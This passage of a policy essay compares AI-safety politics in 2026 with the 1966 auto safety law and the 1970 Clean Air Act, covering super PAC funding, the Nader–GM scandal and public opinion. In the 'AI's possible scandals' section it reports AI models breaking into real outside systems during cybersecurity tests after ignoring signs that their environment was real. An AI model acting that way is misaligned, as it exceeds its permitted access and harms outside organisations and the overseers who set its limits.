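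The elections also did not test what voters thought of AI rules. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Jenkins reports that the Tech Oversight Project collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs and found that most did not discuss AI. An AI super PAC can help a candidate without mentioning AI, whereas tobacco companies fighting a ballot measure had to persuade voters about smoking rules or taxes.

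### Whether the safety side resembles the campaigners of the 1960s

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of the same industry, whose companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Both companies are worth close to $1 trillion. Unlike Nader, who had no car maker behind him, Public First is backed by a company with a direct financial interest in how governments regulate AI. If the two companies do belong to one side, the contest between the two networks is largely an argument within a rich industry, and the general public may agree with one network without having much say over it.

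Public First's dependence on Anthropic strengthens this objection. Anthropic provided two-fifths of the group's total of about $100 million, which consists of the $80 million that Public First Action had announced in June and the company's July gift. The group might find it hard to campaign for a rule that Anthropic opposed. Its donors also include employees of other AI companies, who may have personal reasons for wanting safer products but also earn their living from the industry.

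The opposite view is that the two sides remain unequal even with one sympathetic company's support. Anthropic's $40 million cannot be spent on elections, and most lobbying by the other large technology firms has no safety-minded equivalent of similar size. Transformer reports that Carson has always conceded that Public First has only a fraction of Leading the Future's money. He argues that it needs less because public opinion is on its side. Health advocates argued much the same about tobacco taxes.

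Both views are partly right, because they concern different kinds of money. The safety side has far less wealth than its opponents and probably spends far less on lobbying, but by June 2026 it had spent more than they had on federal elections. Smaller groups without corporate backing, such as Steinhauser's, resemble the campaigners of the 1960s more than Public First does.

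## Scandal and congressional hearings: the 1966 motor vehicle safety law

Ralph Nader and other critics of the carmakers had little money for lobbying or advertising. They won national attention in March 1966, when the press revealed that General Motors (GM) had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. But doctors and engineers had been working on car safety for years by then, and President Johnson had proposed a safety law a week before GM admitted to the investigation. The scandal therefore can't explain why Congress took up the issue, though it may explain why the law was so strong.

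### Blaming the car instead of the driver

In the first half of the century, most people who worked on road safety tried to prevent crashes through the "three Es": engineering better roads, enforcing traffic laws and educating drivers. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'*, an essay that largely takes the car makers' side, credits this approach with cutting deaths per mile driven by 80% between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. But Americans were driving far more, and annual road deaths rose from 34,763 in 1950 to 53,041 in 1966, according to WardsAuto's *Government Assault Forcing Automakers Think Safety and Fight Smog*.

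*Auto Hazard Control* (Kelley, 2004) recounts that a few doctors, engineers and crash investigators had been asking since the 1930s why crashes injured people. They came to distinguish the car's collision with an object from a second collision, in which the people inside hit the dashboard, windscreen or steering wheel, or are thrown onto the road. A manufacturer cannot stop a driver from making a mistake, but it can pad the dashboard, strengthen the door latches and fit a steering column that collapses on impact. In 1952 a Cornell University study found that seat belts like those in aircraft could reduce injuries.

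In 1956 Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer, used this research to argue in the Harvard Law Review that injured people should be able to sue car makers for negligence if the companies knew how to protect passengers and chose not to. Nader, then a law student, called Katz to say he was delighted with the article.

The manufacturers were less interested in safety. Ford promoted safety features in 1956, and when the model sold poorly, the industry dropped safety from its advertising, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history written for the Federal Highway Administration. A decade later, Ford's Lee Iacocca was still saying that "styling sells cars and safety does not", according to Time's *Why Cars Must and Can Be Made Safer*.

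Two magazine articles brought the argument into politics in April 1959. Nader wrote one for The Nation. The other, "Epidemic on the Highways" in The Reporter, drew more attention. It was written by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an academic who had worked for the governor of New York and later became a senator. He treated road deaths as a public health problem and suggested that if the industry would not act, government inspectors should check cars as they already checked meat.

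Moynihan later told the Senate that it made more sense to concentrate on a handful of executives than to try to reform 80 million drivers. The argument was also attractive to politicians because laws on car design, unlike laws against bad driving, would put the burden on four big companies rather than on voters, at least until the companies raised their prices. In James Q. Wilson's terms, blaming the car moved road safety from majoritarian to entrepreneurial politics.

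### The Ribicoff hearings

In December 1964 Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, read a newspaper article about the second collision. He had campaigned for road safety as governor, but he said he had never before heard of the car as a factor in accidents. Ribicoff chaired a subcommittee that could investigate how federal agencies dealt with the problem. His aide Jerome Sonosky soon met Nader, who was working for Moynihan at the Department of Labor, and recruited him as an unpaid adviser. The subcommittee held 11 hearings between March 1965 and March 1966 and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*.

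The press and most of the subcommittee's other members stayed away from the first hearings. Officials from the departments of Commerce and of Health, Education and Welfare testified that they saw no need for the federal government to do more.

GM sent its chairman, Frederic Donner, and its president, James Roche, to a crowded Senate hearing in July 1965. Senator Robert Kennedy asked how much the company spent on safety research, and neither man knew. Roche eventually said $1.25 million. Kennedy then made them state GM's profit for the previous year, which was $1.7 billion.

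The comparison was unfair, because the $1.25 million covered only research outside the company. GM later put its total spending on safety at $193 million a year, about 150 times as much, although that included engineering, testing and driver training. The correction came too late to undo the damage. Despite its money, GM had no more success correcting the comparison than California's anti-smoking campaigners would have in 1978 correcting the tobacco industry's mistake about No Smoking signs.

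Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. It opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, a small rear-engined GM car, and argued that the 1960–63 models were liable to go out of control and roll over. The book sold steadily but not spectacularly.

### The detectives

GM was facing more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair, and it wanted to know whether Nader was working with the lawyers who brought them. Shortly before the book's release, it hired an attorney, who hired a detective agency run by Vincent Gillen. The detectives pretended to be checking Nader's suitability for a job. They asked his friends and relatives why he wasn't married, and whether he might be anti-Semitic because his parents were born in Lebanon. Nader also reported harassing phone calls and approaches from young women who he thought were trying to compromise him. GM denied using women as lures.

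On 11 February 1966, the day after Nader first testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building. A guard became suspicious and alerted the police, who told the men to leave. When Sonosky heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

The New Republic, The New York Times and others published the story in early March. On 9 March GM admitted to a "routine investigation" of Nader's links to the Corvair lawsuits but denied harassment. Ribicoff, who thought the company might have tried to intimidate a Senate witness, summoned Roche to a televised hearing on 22 March. Roche apologised to Nader and the subcommittee. He accepted responsibility for the investigation but said he had not known about it at the time. Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* records that Ribicoff had read the detectives' reports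 and told Nader that a $6,700 investigation had found nothing against him. *Unsafe at Any Speed* became a bestseller.

Evidence from Nader's later lawsuit contradicted GM's description of the investigation as routine. Gillen had secretly recorded his conversation with GM's attorney, and Nader's lawyers obtained the recording. The attorney had asked about Nader's politics, drinking and sex life, and the two men had discussed finding something "to shut him up". GM eventually settled the case.

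The scandal gave reporters a better story than crash research did, because anyone could follow a story about the world's largest company spying on one man, while few newspaper readers wanted to know about technical subjects such as door latches.

It also made the industry's promises harder to believe. In April John Bugas, a Ford vice president speaking for all the manufacturers, proposed that they police their own safety through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. He suggested they had not pooled their safety research because they feared antitrust prosecution. The next day Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, read out a letter from the government's chief antitrust lawyer, who wrote that companies were free to cooperate on safety, and that the Justice Department was investigating the car makers because they had cooperated "to suppress, not to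 promote" devices that cut pollution, as Time reported.

Finally, the scandal made opposing the bill politically riskier. A senator who argued for voluntary standards in April, after GM's detectives had followed a witness into the Senate's offices, would have looked like a friend of the company, though the same argument might have seemed cautious in February. The journalist Elizabeth Drew wrote in The Atlantic Monthly that "automobile safety was good politics" and described politicians competing to lead on the issue.

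### How the bill changed, and what the industry kept

Johnson's original bill, of 2 March, allowed but did not require the government to set safety standards, and none would have applied before the 1970 models. Ribicoff objected that 50 million new cars would leave the factories before then, according to Time's *Toward Safer Cars*. Kennedy asked the Commerce Committee to bring the date forward to the 1968 models, according to Time's *Steps Toward Safety*. In April Time reported that Congress was in a mood to pass a law "far stricter than anyone thought possible just a few months ago". The White House indicated that Johnson would be happy to sign one.

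The committee rewrote the bill along these lines, requiring the Secretary of Commerce to issue a first set of standards by 31 January 1967 and a revised set a year later. The industry asked Congress to leave the timing open and to make the federal government work through a safety commission run by the states. The Justice Department advised that this would leave the industry largely in charge of when new safety devices appeared, and Congress refused. The Senate passed the strengthened bill by 76 votes to 0. The House version was stronger still, and most of it became law.

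The manufacturers did win several concessions.

- The committee dropped criminal penalties for individual executives, as the industry had requested, according to Papers Past's *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S*, a press report from that June.
- Fines were $1,000 for each violation, but with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series. A company would reach the limit after 400 faulty cars, and $400,000 was about two hours' worth of the profit that Donner and Roche had reported to Kennedy.
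- The Secretary could give manufacturers more time for major innovations.
- Manufacturers had to tell buyers about safety defects but did not have to repair them free of charge. A 1973 Senate report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) confirms that free repair was still up to the company. Congress made it compulsory the following year.

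The first standards were also likely to be easy to meet. Since 1964 Congress had required safety features in the cars the federal government bought. Papers Past reported that the Secretary would probably adopt those requirements for all cars, and that the four big manufacturers already met them.

Once the industry could no longer stop the law, it offered its support, provided that the government was "reasonable" about the standards, as Time's *Set for Safety* put it. Before Johnson signed the bill, the manufacturers hired Thomas Mann, a retired diplomat and a friend of the president, to represent them in Washington for about $100,000 a year. He would deal with the new safety agency while it wrote the rules, a process that few members of the public would follow.

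### Would a law have passed without the scandal?

The political scientist Jack Walker's explanation gives GM's detectives a much smaller role. In *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977), he argued that some senators are always looking for new causes, and that they prefer problems that affect many people, are shown by convincing evidence to be serious, and have an easily understood solution. For road safety, Walker compared the death rate with the amount of technical research being published and the space The New York Times gave the subject.

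Walker's explanation fits the early part of the story well. Crashes could kill anyone who travelled by car, deaths were rising, and doctors, crash researchers, Katz and Moynihan had spent a decade developing the case against car design. The government's purchasing requirements offered an easily understood solution. Without those existing standards, Congress could hardly have demanded the first set within five months of the law's signing. Ribicoff had begun his hearings almost a year before anyone followed Nader into a Senate building.

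The evidence was less straightforward than Walker's scheme implies, because the two sides disagreed about how to measure the problem. The National Safety Council, a private body partly funded by the car industry, compiled the country's accident figures and preferred to measure deaths per mile driven. Its statistician told Ribicoff that no expert had found a better measure. Nader called it biased, partly because it left out people who survived with serious injuries. Deaths per mile were much lower than in the 1920s, but the total number of deaths was rising.

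Votes on a second law suggest that Congress would have acted on road safety even without the scandal. The Highway Safety Act, which Johnson signed on the same day, required the states to run safety programmes. The House passed it by 317 votes to 3, though it put no burden on GM and there had been no scandal about state driving tests. The comparison is imperfect because the act benefited from publicity around the car bill.

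People who followed the car bill closely thought the scandal had made it stronger. Dan Cordtz, who covered it for Fortune, reported that many of the bill's strong supporters considered GM's conduct "the most important single factor" in creating the climate for a tough law. Automotive News, a trade paper, said the law was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. But GM had embarrassed itself badly twice in those 15 months, first at the July 1965 hearing and then in the scandal over its detectives. Politicians may also have found it easier to tell a reporter that they were angry with GM than that they wanted credit before the November elections.

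Some federal law would probably have passed in 1966 or soon afterwards even without the scandal. The scandal probably both helped turn optional standards into compulsory ones and brought them forward by two model years. That was still a large effect. More than nine million new American cars were sold each year at the time, so two model years meant some 18 million vehicles.

### Whether the case against Detroit was fair

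Kenneth Whyte argues in his book *The Sack of Detroit* (2021) that Congress punished GM with little interest in whether the new rules would work. Quillette's essay makes the same case. It says that by 1965 manufacturers were already adopting nearly all the changes to car interiors that doctors had asked for, because the government required them in the cars it bought. Energy-absorbing steering columns and better door locks, which later saved tens of thousands of lives, predate the 1966 law. The essay argues that Congress should have pursued drunk drivers and people who did not wear seat belts, but that it blamed Detroit instead because drivers vote.

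Whyte's side of the argument is persuasive on the Corvair. Federal safety officials later tested the car and found that it handled at least as well as some of its contemporaries. By September 1966, GM had won three of the Corvair suits and lost one, 17 had been dismissed or settled, and 133 were pending. Nader was also less of an outsider than he appeared. He was advising the subcommittee that called him as a witness, and a government department had been paying him.

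Hour Detroit's *'The Sack of Detroit' is Unfair on Almost Any Page* replies that Whyte is as selective with evidence as he accuses Nader of being. Whyte blames the campaign for much of Detroit's later decline, but the review points out that foreign manufacturers had to meet the same standards and still won over American drivers. It also says rear-engined cars are less safe, citing the higher premiums insurers charge for them. Those premiums are weaker evidence about the Corvair than the government's tests of the car itself.

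In February 1966, the head of the National Safety Council argued that the companies were improving their cars without a law. Ribicoff asked whether they would have gone along with some of the government's requirements if the Senate had not called them in to testify. Neither man could prove his point, because the purchasing rules and the hearings had come within months of each other. Robert Lutz, who became a senior GM executive and disliked Nader and his book, conceded 50 years later that "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety".

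How many lives the law saved is also disputed. A Center for Auto Safety analysis, announced in The Nation's *On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's 'Unsafe at Any Speed'* (2015), credited safety measures since 1966 with saving 3.5 million lives. Quillette's essay objects that this total includes lives saved by seat belt and drink-driving laws, which did not depend on better car design.

If Whyte is right that the evidence against GM's cars was thin, the scandal must have been more powerful than its admirers suppose, because it produced a strong law anyway. Campaigners might find that encouraging, but it also carries a risk for them, because legislators can learn from anger at a company whom to regulate but very little about what to require. The 1966 law put seat belts in every new car, but Kelley notes that for two decades fewer than 15% of motorists routinely wore them.

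### When a shocking event changes policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied when earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents lead to new policy. He called these events potential focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time.

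Birkland found that the policy response to a disaster depended on more than the damage. Earthquakes helped bring about new federal policy because seismologists and engineers had organised and knew what they wanted from Congress. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but there was no comparable group for them, and Congress mostly paid for repairs. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill led to a law the next year partly because Congress had been arguing over oil spill bills since the 1970s and could revive one.

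The GM affair only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and public, but GM's investigation of Nader injured nobody and revealed nothing about whether cars were safe. The harm was the road deaths, which happened one or two at a time every day, so no single crash became a focusing event. The scandal gave the public a single event to react to. It then had much the effect Birkland would expect, because Ribicoff, Nader and the doctors had their proposals ready.

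### AI's possible scandals

Several frontier AI incidents in 2026 could have played the same part. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

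Then, in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to the risks. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

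It is hard to trace a bill to any one of these events. The bill closest in time to them is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. The timing suggests that the incidents and Coxon's resignation may have drawn attention to the bill, but does not show that they caused it. No hearing about these events has had an effect close to that of Roche's apology.

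One reason may be that the companies announced the test incidents themselves. GM's investigation became a scandal because GM had kept it secret and then left the worst parts out of its first statement, so each new detail made the company look more dishonest. When a developer publishes its own account, with the cause and an admission of fault, reporters have less to uncover. The company can also cite that account as evidence of its honesty, even if campaigners cite the incident as evidence of danger.

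The AI incidents also had no victim like Nader, whom television viewers could see and sympathise with. GM's executives were responsible for the attack on him, whereas in the AI tests the intruder was a model, the immediate cause was a technical mistake and the victims were mostly organisations. A company can describe such incidents as an engineering problem, which is partly true.

The Axios report is closer to the GM pattern because it revealed doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic had not made public. Neither company denied having concerns. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In early December the story was less than two weeks old, so it was too soon to judge its effect on Congress. In 1966, Roche apologised on television within three weeks of the first articles.

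A smaller leak, about lobbying rather than a dangerous product, had a quicker result. In October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates attacked the bill as weak. Within days Anthropic said that the provision overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that provision, according to The Next Web.

Voluntary disclosure can still be useful if legislators follow it up. In April 1966 GM announced a recall of 1.5 million cars because slush could freeze the accelerator in place. In response, Ribicoff asked every manufacturer for its private messages to dealers about defects since 1960, and the companies agreed. The messages showed, for example, that Lincoln had recalled 40,000 cars with brakes that tended to overheat. Congress could likewise ask AI developers for their internal records of incidents,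 including those they chose not to publish.

Campaigners would then need to agree on what to ask for. In 1966 they had a list of features, such as padded dashboards, that engineers had tested and the government was already buying. Nobody yet has a fix that well understood for a model that breaks into other companies' computers, and current proposals range from compulsory testing to a ban on building anything more capable.

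## Public opinion and rivalry between politicians: Earth Day and the Clean Air Act of 1970

Supporters of the Clean Air Act of 1970 had two advantages, even without a scandal like the one over General Motors' detectives. The public had recently become very worried about pollution, and the two politicians with the most influence over the law expected to run against each other for president in 1972. They were President Richard Nixon, a Republican, and Senator Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution.

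### A sudden rise in concern

The share of Americans who told pollsters that air pollution was a very or somewhat serious problem where they lived rose from 28% in 1965 to 53% in 1967 and 69% in 1970, according to Layzer and Rinfret's *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (2019). More than half of that increase had happened by 1967, but majority concern did not produce a strong law by itself. The Air Quality Act that Congress passed that year left standards to the states and set no deadlines or penalties.

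The larger change after 1967 was in how many people saw pollution as a leading national problem. When pollsters asked people in May 1969 to name the country's most important domestic problems, only 1% mentioned pollution or ecology. Two years later 25% did, more than mentioned unemployment, race or crime. Unlike the question about local air, this one didn't bring up pollution, so people had to think of it themselves.

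Pollution had not suddenly become worse, and some kinds were declining because cities had banned the burning of rubbish and fewer homes used coal for heating. But in early 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and covered miles of beaches with oil, and that June an oily river in Cleveland caught fire. Although neither event had much to do with air, both helped a law on air pollution because the public had begun to treat oil spills, dirty rivers and smog as one problem, "the environment". The New York Times index had no such heading in 1955, but it had two entries under it in 1965 and 86 paragraphs in 1970.

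### Earth Day and its long-run effects

Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin proposed a national day of teaching and protest, and hired Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old law student, to organise it on a budget of $125,000. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970, so the organisers spent less than a cent per participant. According to *A Big Agenda* (Vogel, 1987), they refused contributions offered by Ford, Mobil and Standard Oil of New Jersey. Congress went into recess, and scores of its members spoke at the events.

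Earth Day cannot have started work on the Act, because Nixon had already sent Congress a clean air bill in February. It may have made Congress move faster. It is hard to establish whether the day itself had any effect, because towns with large rallies probably already cared more about the environment.

Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, avoided this problem by using the weather on Earth Day. Rain keeps people at home, and whether a town had unusually bad weather that day had nothing to do with its politics. The researchers combined weather reports with later attitude surveys, air quality tests and birth records (Notre Dame Magazine). Places with bad weather on Earth Day had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years later, especially among people who were of school age in 1970. They also had more carbon monoxide in the air, and babies born there in the following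 decades had a higher risk of congenital abnormalities, though the University of Notre Dame's *Study of Earth Day at 50* calls the increase small.

The health result depends on rain leading to smaller crowds, then weaker local concern, dirtier air and harm to babies, and any of these steps could be wrong. The method also cannot measure Earth Day's influence on Congress, because rainy and sunny towns got the same federal law.

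### Nixon and Muskie raise the stakes

In December 1969 Muskie introduced a bill that proposed only modest changes to the 1967 Act. Nixon's February 1970 bill was stronger, as Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke point out in Salon. It called for national air quality standards in place of regional ones. Muskie responded in March with a new bill, but he still mainly wanted agencies to carry out the existing law better.

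Nixon cared much more about the election than about air pollution. According to *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020), he told an aide, "Don't try to 'out-clean' Mr. Muskie", and asked for a position between those of Muskie's committee and its more conservative House counterpart.

Muskie was also under attack from his own side. In May a study group working for Ralph Nader published a report, *Vanishing Air*, that called him "the chief architect of the disastrous Air Quality Act of 1967" and accused him of losing interest in air pollution until Nixon threatened to take the issue from him. Muskie's reputation as the Senate's leader on pollution was one of his main strengths as a presidential candidate, and the press covered the accusations widely. Over the summer his subcommittee wrote a bill with tighter deadlines and tougher standards than Nixon's.

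Vogel calls the contest a "bidding war". Businesses lobbied against the resulting bill, but quietly, because they feared seeming to favour pollution. In December Nixon invited several of the law's congressional authors to watch him sign it, but not Muskie.

*Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (Schroeder, 1998) estimates how many votes were at stake. Eleven national environmental groups had about 1.1 million members in 1972. If four times as many people were willing to vote on the issue, they would have equaled about 6% of the 73 million who voted in 1968. The multiplier is a guess, but Nixon won that election by less than one percentage point. In a survey Schroeder cites, 15% of the public said they would probably not vote for a candidate whose environmental views they disagreed with.

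Politicians could compete for these voters even if none of the voters joined or funded an organisation, because the free rider problem matters much less for voting, as Olson had recognised.

### The 90% cut in car emissions

The Act required cars made from 1975 on to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than the 1970 standards allowed. The Nixon administration had proposed a target date of 1980. Nobody was yet selling such a car, so this was a technology-forcing standard, a rule that sets a deadline for performance industry cannot yet deliver.

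The carmakers replied that they might not be able to invent the necessary devices in time, and that changing their production lines would take even longer. Car dealers in Kentucky sent telegrams of protest to John Sherman Cooper, the senior Republican on the Public Works Committee, according to a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970). Cooper accepted much of their case, saying that nobody knew whether the industry could meet the date, and that the rule would cost the companies large sums and might raise car prices.

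He supported the deadline anyway, because he thought the companies would not make their best effort without one. He also pointed out that a car lasted ten years on average. Even if the industry met the 1975 deadline, replacing the older cars would take until about 1985, and each year of delay would push that date back.

The bill gave the companies some protection. They could ask for one extra year and share pollution-control technology without breaking antitrust law. Cooper and Muskie both said the industry could come back to Congress if no clean engine was ready. Congress later postponed the deadline.

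The carmakers' main difficulty was that senators no longer believed them. By 1966 the Justice Department was investigating them for suppressing pollution controls, and the government settled the resulting lawsuit in September 1969. Daniels and colleagues also recount a meeting at which company representatives insisted that the standard was impossible. During the meeting, a technical expert from GM followed Thomas Jorling, the committee Republicans' lawyer, to the toilet and told him that if Congress ordered a clean car, "we will build a clean car". One engineer's confidence was weak evidence that carmakers could mass-produce such a car within five years, but it confirmed what the senators already suspected.

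### The politicians' dilemma

Nixon and Muskie may both have ended up supporting a stricter law than either of them wanted. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued this in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) and called it a "politicians' dilemma". It works like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

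An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each man thinks a strict law is 2 points worse than a moderate one because of its cost to industry, and a strict law will pass if either man backs it. If only one of them backs a strict law, he gains votes worth 5 points and his rival loses 5. If they back the same kind of law, neither gains votes.

| | Nixon backs a moderate law | Nixon backs a strict law |
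|---|---|---|
| **Muskie backs a moderate law** | Muskie 0, Nixon 0 | Muskie −7, Nixon 3 |
| **Muskie backs a strict law** | Muskie 3, Nixon −7 | Muskie −2, Nixon −2 |

If Nixon backs a moderate law, Muskie gets 3 points by backing a strict one and 0 by matching him. If Nixon backs a strict law, Muskie loses 2 points by matching him and 7 by backing a moderate one. Each man does better by backing the strict law, whatever the other does. They therefore both back it and lose 2 points each, although they could have had 0 each by agreeing on a moderate law.

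The outcome depends on how closely the public follows the issue. If interest is lower and the votes are worth only 1 point, a politician who backs a strict law against a moderate rival gains 1 point in votes but loses 2 in policy. Each man will then stay moderate as long as the other does. But if one of them backs a strict law, the other should follow, because he would lose 2 points by following and 3 by refusing. A single politician with unusual convictions could therefore still lead both to back a strict law.

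According to Schroeder, Elliott and his co-authors also thought that the environmental groups' weakness made the law stricter. A respected organisation could have told voters that a moderate law was good enough, which would have protected either man if his rival proposed a stricter one. In 1970 the groups were too new to have that authority.

Nixon's behaviour fits the theory only roughly. He never proposed anything as strict as Muskie's bill, and the White House pressed the House and Senate negotiators to soften the rules for cars. His real choice came at the end of the year, when he could either sign the bill or veto it and let Muskie campaign against the veto.

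Nixon made the opposite choice in October 1972, when he vetoed the Clean Water Act. The veto fits the theory, because Muskie's presidential campaign had failed by then and Nixon had less to fear. But he also had a separate reason for it, since the law committed the government to spending about $18 billion on sewage treatment. Congress overrode him by the next afternoon, with votes of 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House. By 1972, a strict environmental law no longer needed the support of two presidential rivals to pass.

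### Closed-door work in the Senate

Daniels and colleagues accept that rivalry helped advance the bill, but they argue that the usual story leaves out the people who wrote the bill. Muskie's subcommittee did most of its work in private during the summer of 1970. His chief aide, Leon Billings, remembered ten or eleven men discussing policy in a closed room without lobbyists.

Some of the strictest provisions came from senators who were not Nixon's rivals. Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, pushed for the 1975 deadline. He thought Congress might have to amend it within a few years, but feared that without a date the work would drag on until 2000. Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican with great faith in American engineering, convinced his colleagues that the industry could comply. He also wanted the date written into the law so that companies could not keep lobbying officials for extensions.

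National air quality standards, however, came from the Nixon administration. Muskie had said two years earlier that Congress should avoid "the straitjacket of Federal standards", and he had to be talked out of this view. He also disliked the proposal to let citizens sue polluters and the government.

Rogers (1990), who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, gives a similar explanation in *The Clean Air Act of 1970*. The 1967 Act had relied on regional standards, but by 1970 the government had designated fewer than three dozen of more than 100 regions, and no state had a complete programme. Rogers says Congress meant national standards and deadlines to correct those failures, and he denies that it was rushing to please the public. He does credit Earth Day for the speed with which Congress then acted.

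Participants like Rogers, Billings and Jorling have an obvious reason to emphasise careful drafting over electoral pressure. Surviving notes of the Senate meetings support what Daniels and colleagues report about Eagleton and Baker, but knowing who suggested a provision does not explain why the Senate accepted it. As late as December 1969, Muskie's own bill required regulators to consider whether a standard was technically feasible, but by the following summer he wanted that test removed. The failures of the 1967 Act were visible by December, but Nixon's bill, Earth Day and *Vanishing Air* came later. Rivalry and public attention probably explain why a strict law could pass in 1970, and the subcommittee's work explains why it took the form of health standards and fixed dates.

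### How long public attention lasts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem usually rises and then falls. Experts worry about the problem for years while the public ignores it. Then an alarming event makes people notice, and they become enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Gradually they learn how much a solution would cost and how many people benefit from things as they are. Some get discouraged or bored, and public attention moves to a newer issue.

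He expected public interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, because pollution was visible, affected nearly everyone and could be blamed on a few companies. He also noted that the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the enthusiastic stage usually outlast it.

The period of intense attention was short. Pollution was still near the top of the list in May 1971, but by late 1973 an Arab oil embargo had drivers queuing for petrol. The queues came about four and a half years after the survey in which 1% of people mentioned pollution. A large lead processor took out full-page newspaper advertisements claiming that new limits on lead in petrol would waste a million barrels of oil a day. The claim was never substantiated, but the Environmental Protection Agency, which had opened in December 1970, softened the first year's cuts and extended the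 final deadline.

The historian Samuel Hays, whom Layzer and Rinfret cite, argued that the change in public opinion was permanent because it came from rising living standards. He and Downs could both be right, since people may keep wanting clean air for decades and still worry more about petrol for one winter. Baker's argument for putting dates in the law makes most sense in such periods, when few voters are watching and companies are asking for more time.

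### What Americans think about AI, and how much it matters to them

Opinion about AI in 2026 is about as favourable to campaigners as opinion about air pollution was in 1970. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which cites the Quinnipiac poll, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

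These questions all mention AI, so the 73% is comparable to the 69% who called local air pollution serious in 1970, not to the 25% who named pollution without a prompt a year later. Somebody can tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and still vote on the price of food. Most AI super PAC advertisements did not discuss AI, which suggests that many voters had other priorities. Industry strategists may also have avoided the subject because they knew their position was unpopular.

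Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are the clearest case in which AI has affected how people vote. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

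The opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These harms would fall on their own towns, which makes the opponents easier to organise than the future victims of an AI catastrophe. They also had more reason to seek a vote where they expected to win, so the results may overstate opposition in the rest of the country. And a town that rejects a data centre does not make anybody test a model for dangerous abilities, and the developer can build somewhere else.

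The votes could still help campaigners who are worried about catastrophic risk. An oil spill and a burning river in 1969 helped create support for a law on air pollution, because people had come to see all three as environmental problems. Anger about data centres might likewise turn into support for AI regulation in general. But a politician could satisfy most of these voters with a law on electricity prices and then claim to have dealt with AI.

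### Whether the parties are bidding against each other

Some politicians have started to compete over AI. In the Manhattan primary, Micah Lasher promised to match Alex Bores on AI, which left Bores with less to offer voters who cared about the issue. Representative Greg Casar is Senator Bernie Sanders's partner on the proposed superintelligence ban. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress, according to Reason. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek.

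This is mostly competition on the left. Leading Republicans have so far shown little sign of answering Sanders with a strict bill of their own, as Muskie answered Nixon, even though most Republican voters also think AI is developing too fast. One reason may be that a strict position is riskier for a politician than it was in 1970, when Muskie did not face a super PAC with tens of millions of dollars to spend against candidates who favoured regulation. In terms of the payoff matrix, a strict policy has a larger downside and the votes may be worth less, so each party can stay moderate as long as the other does.

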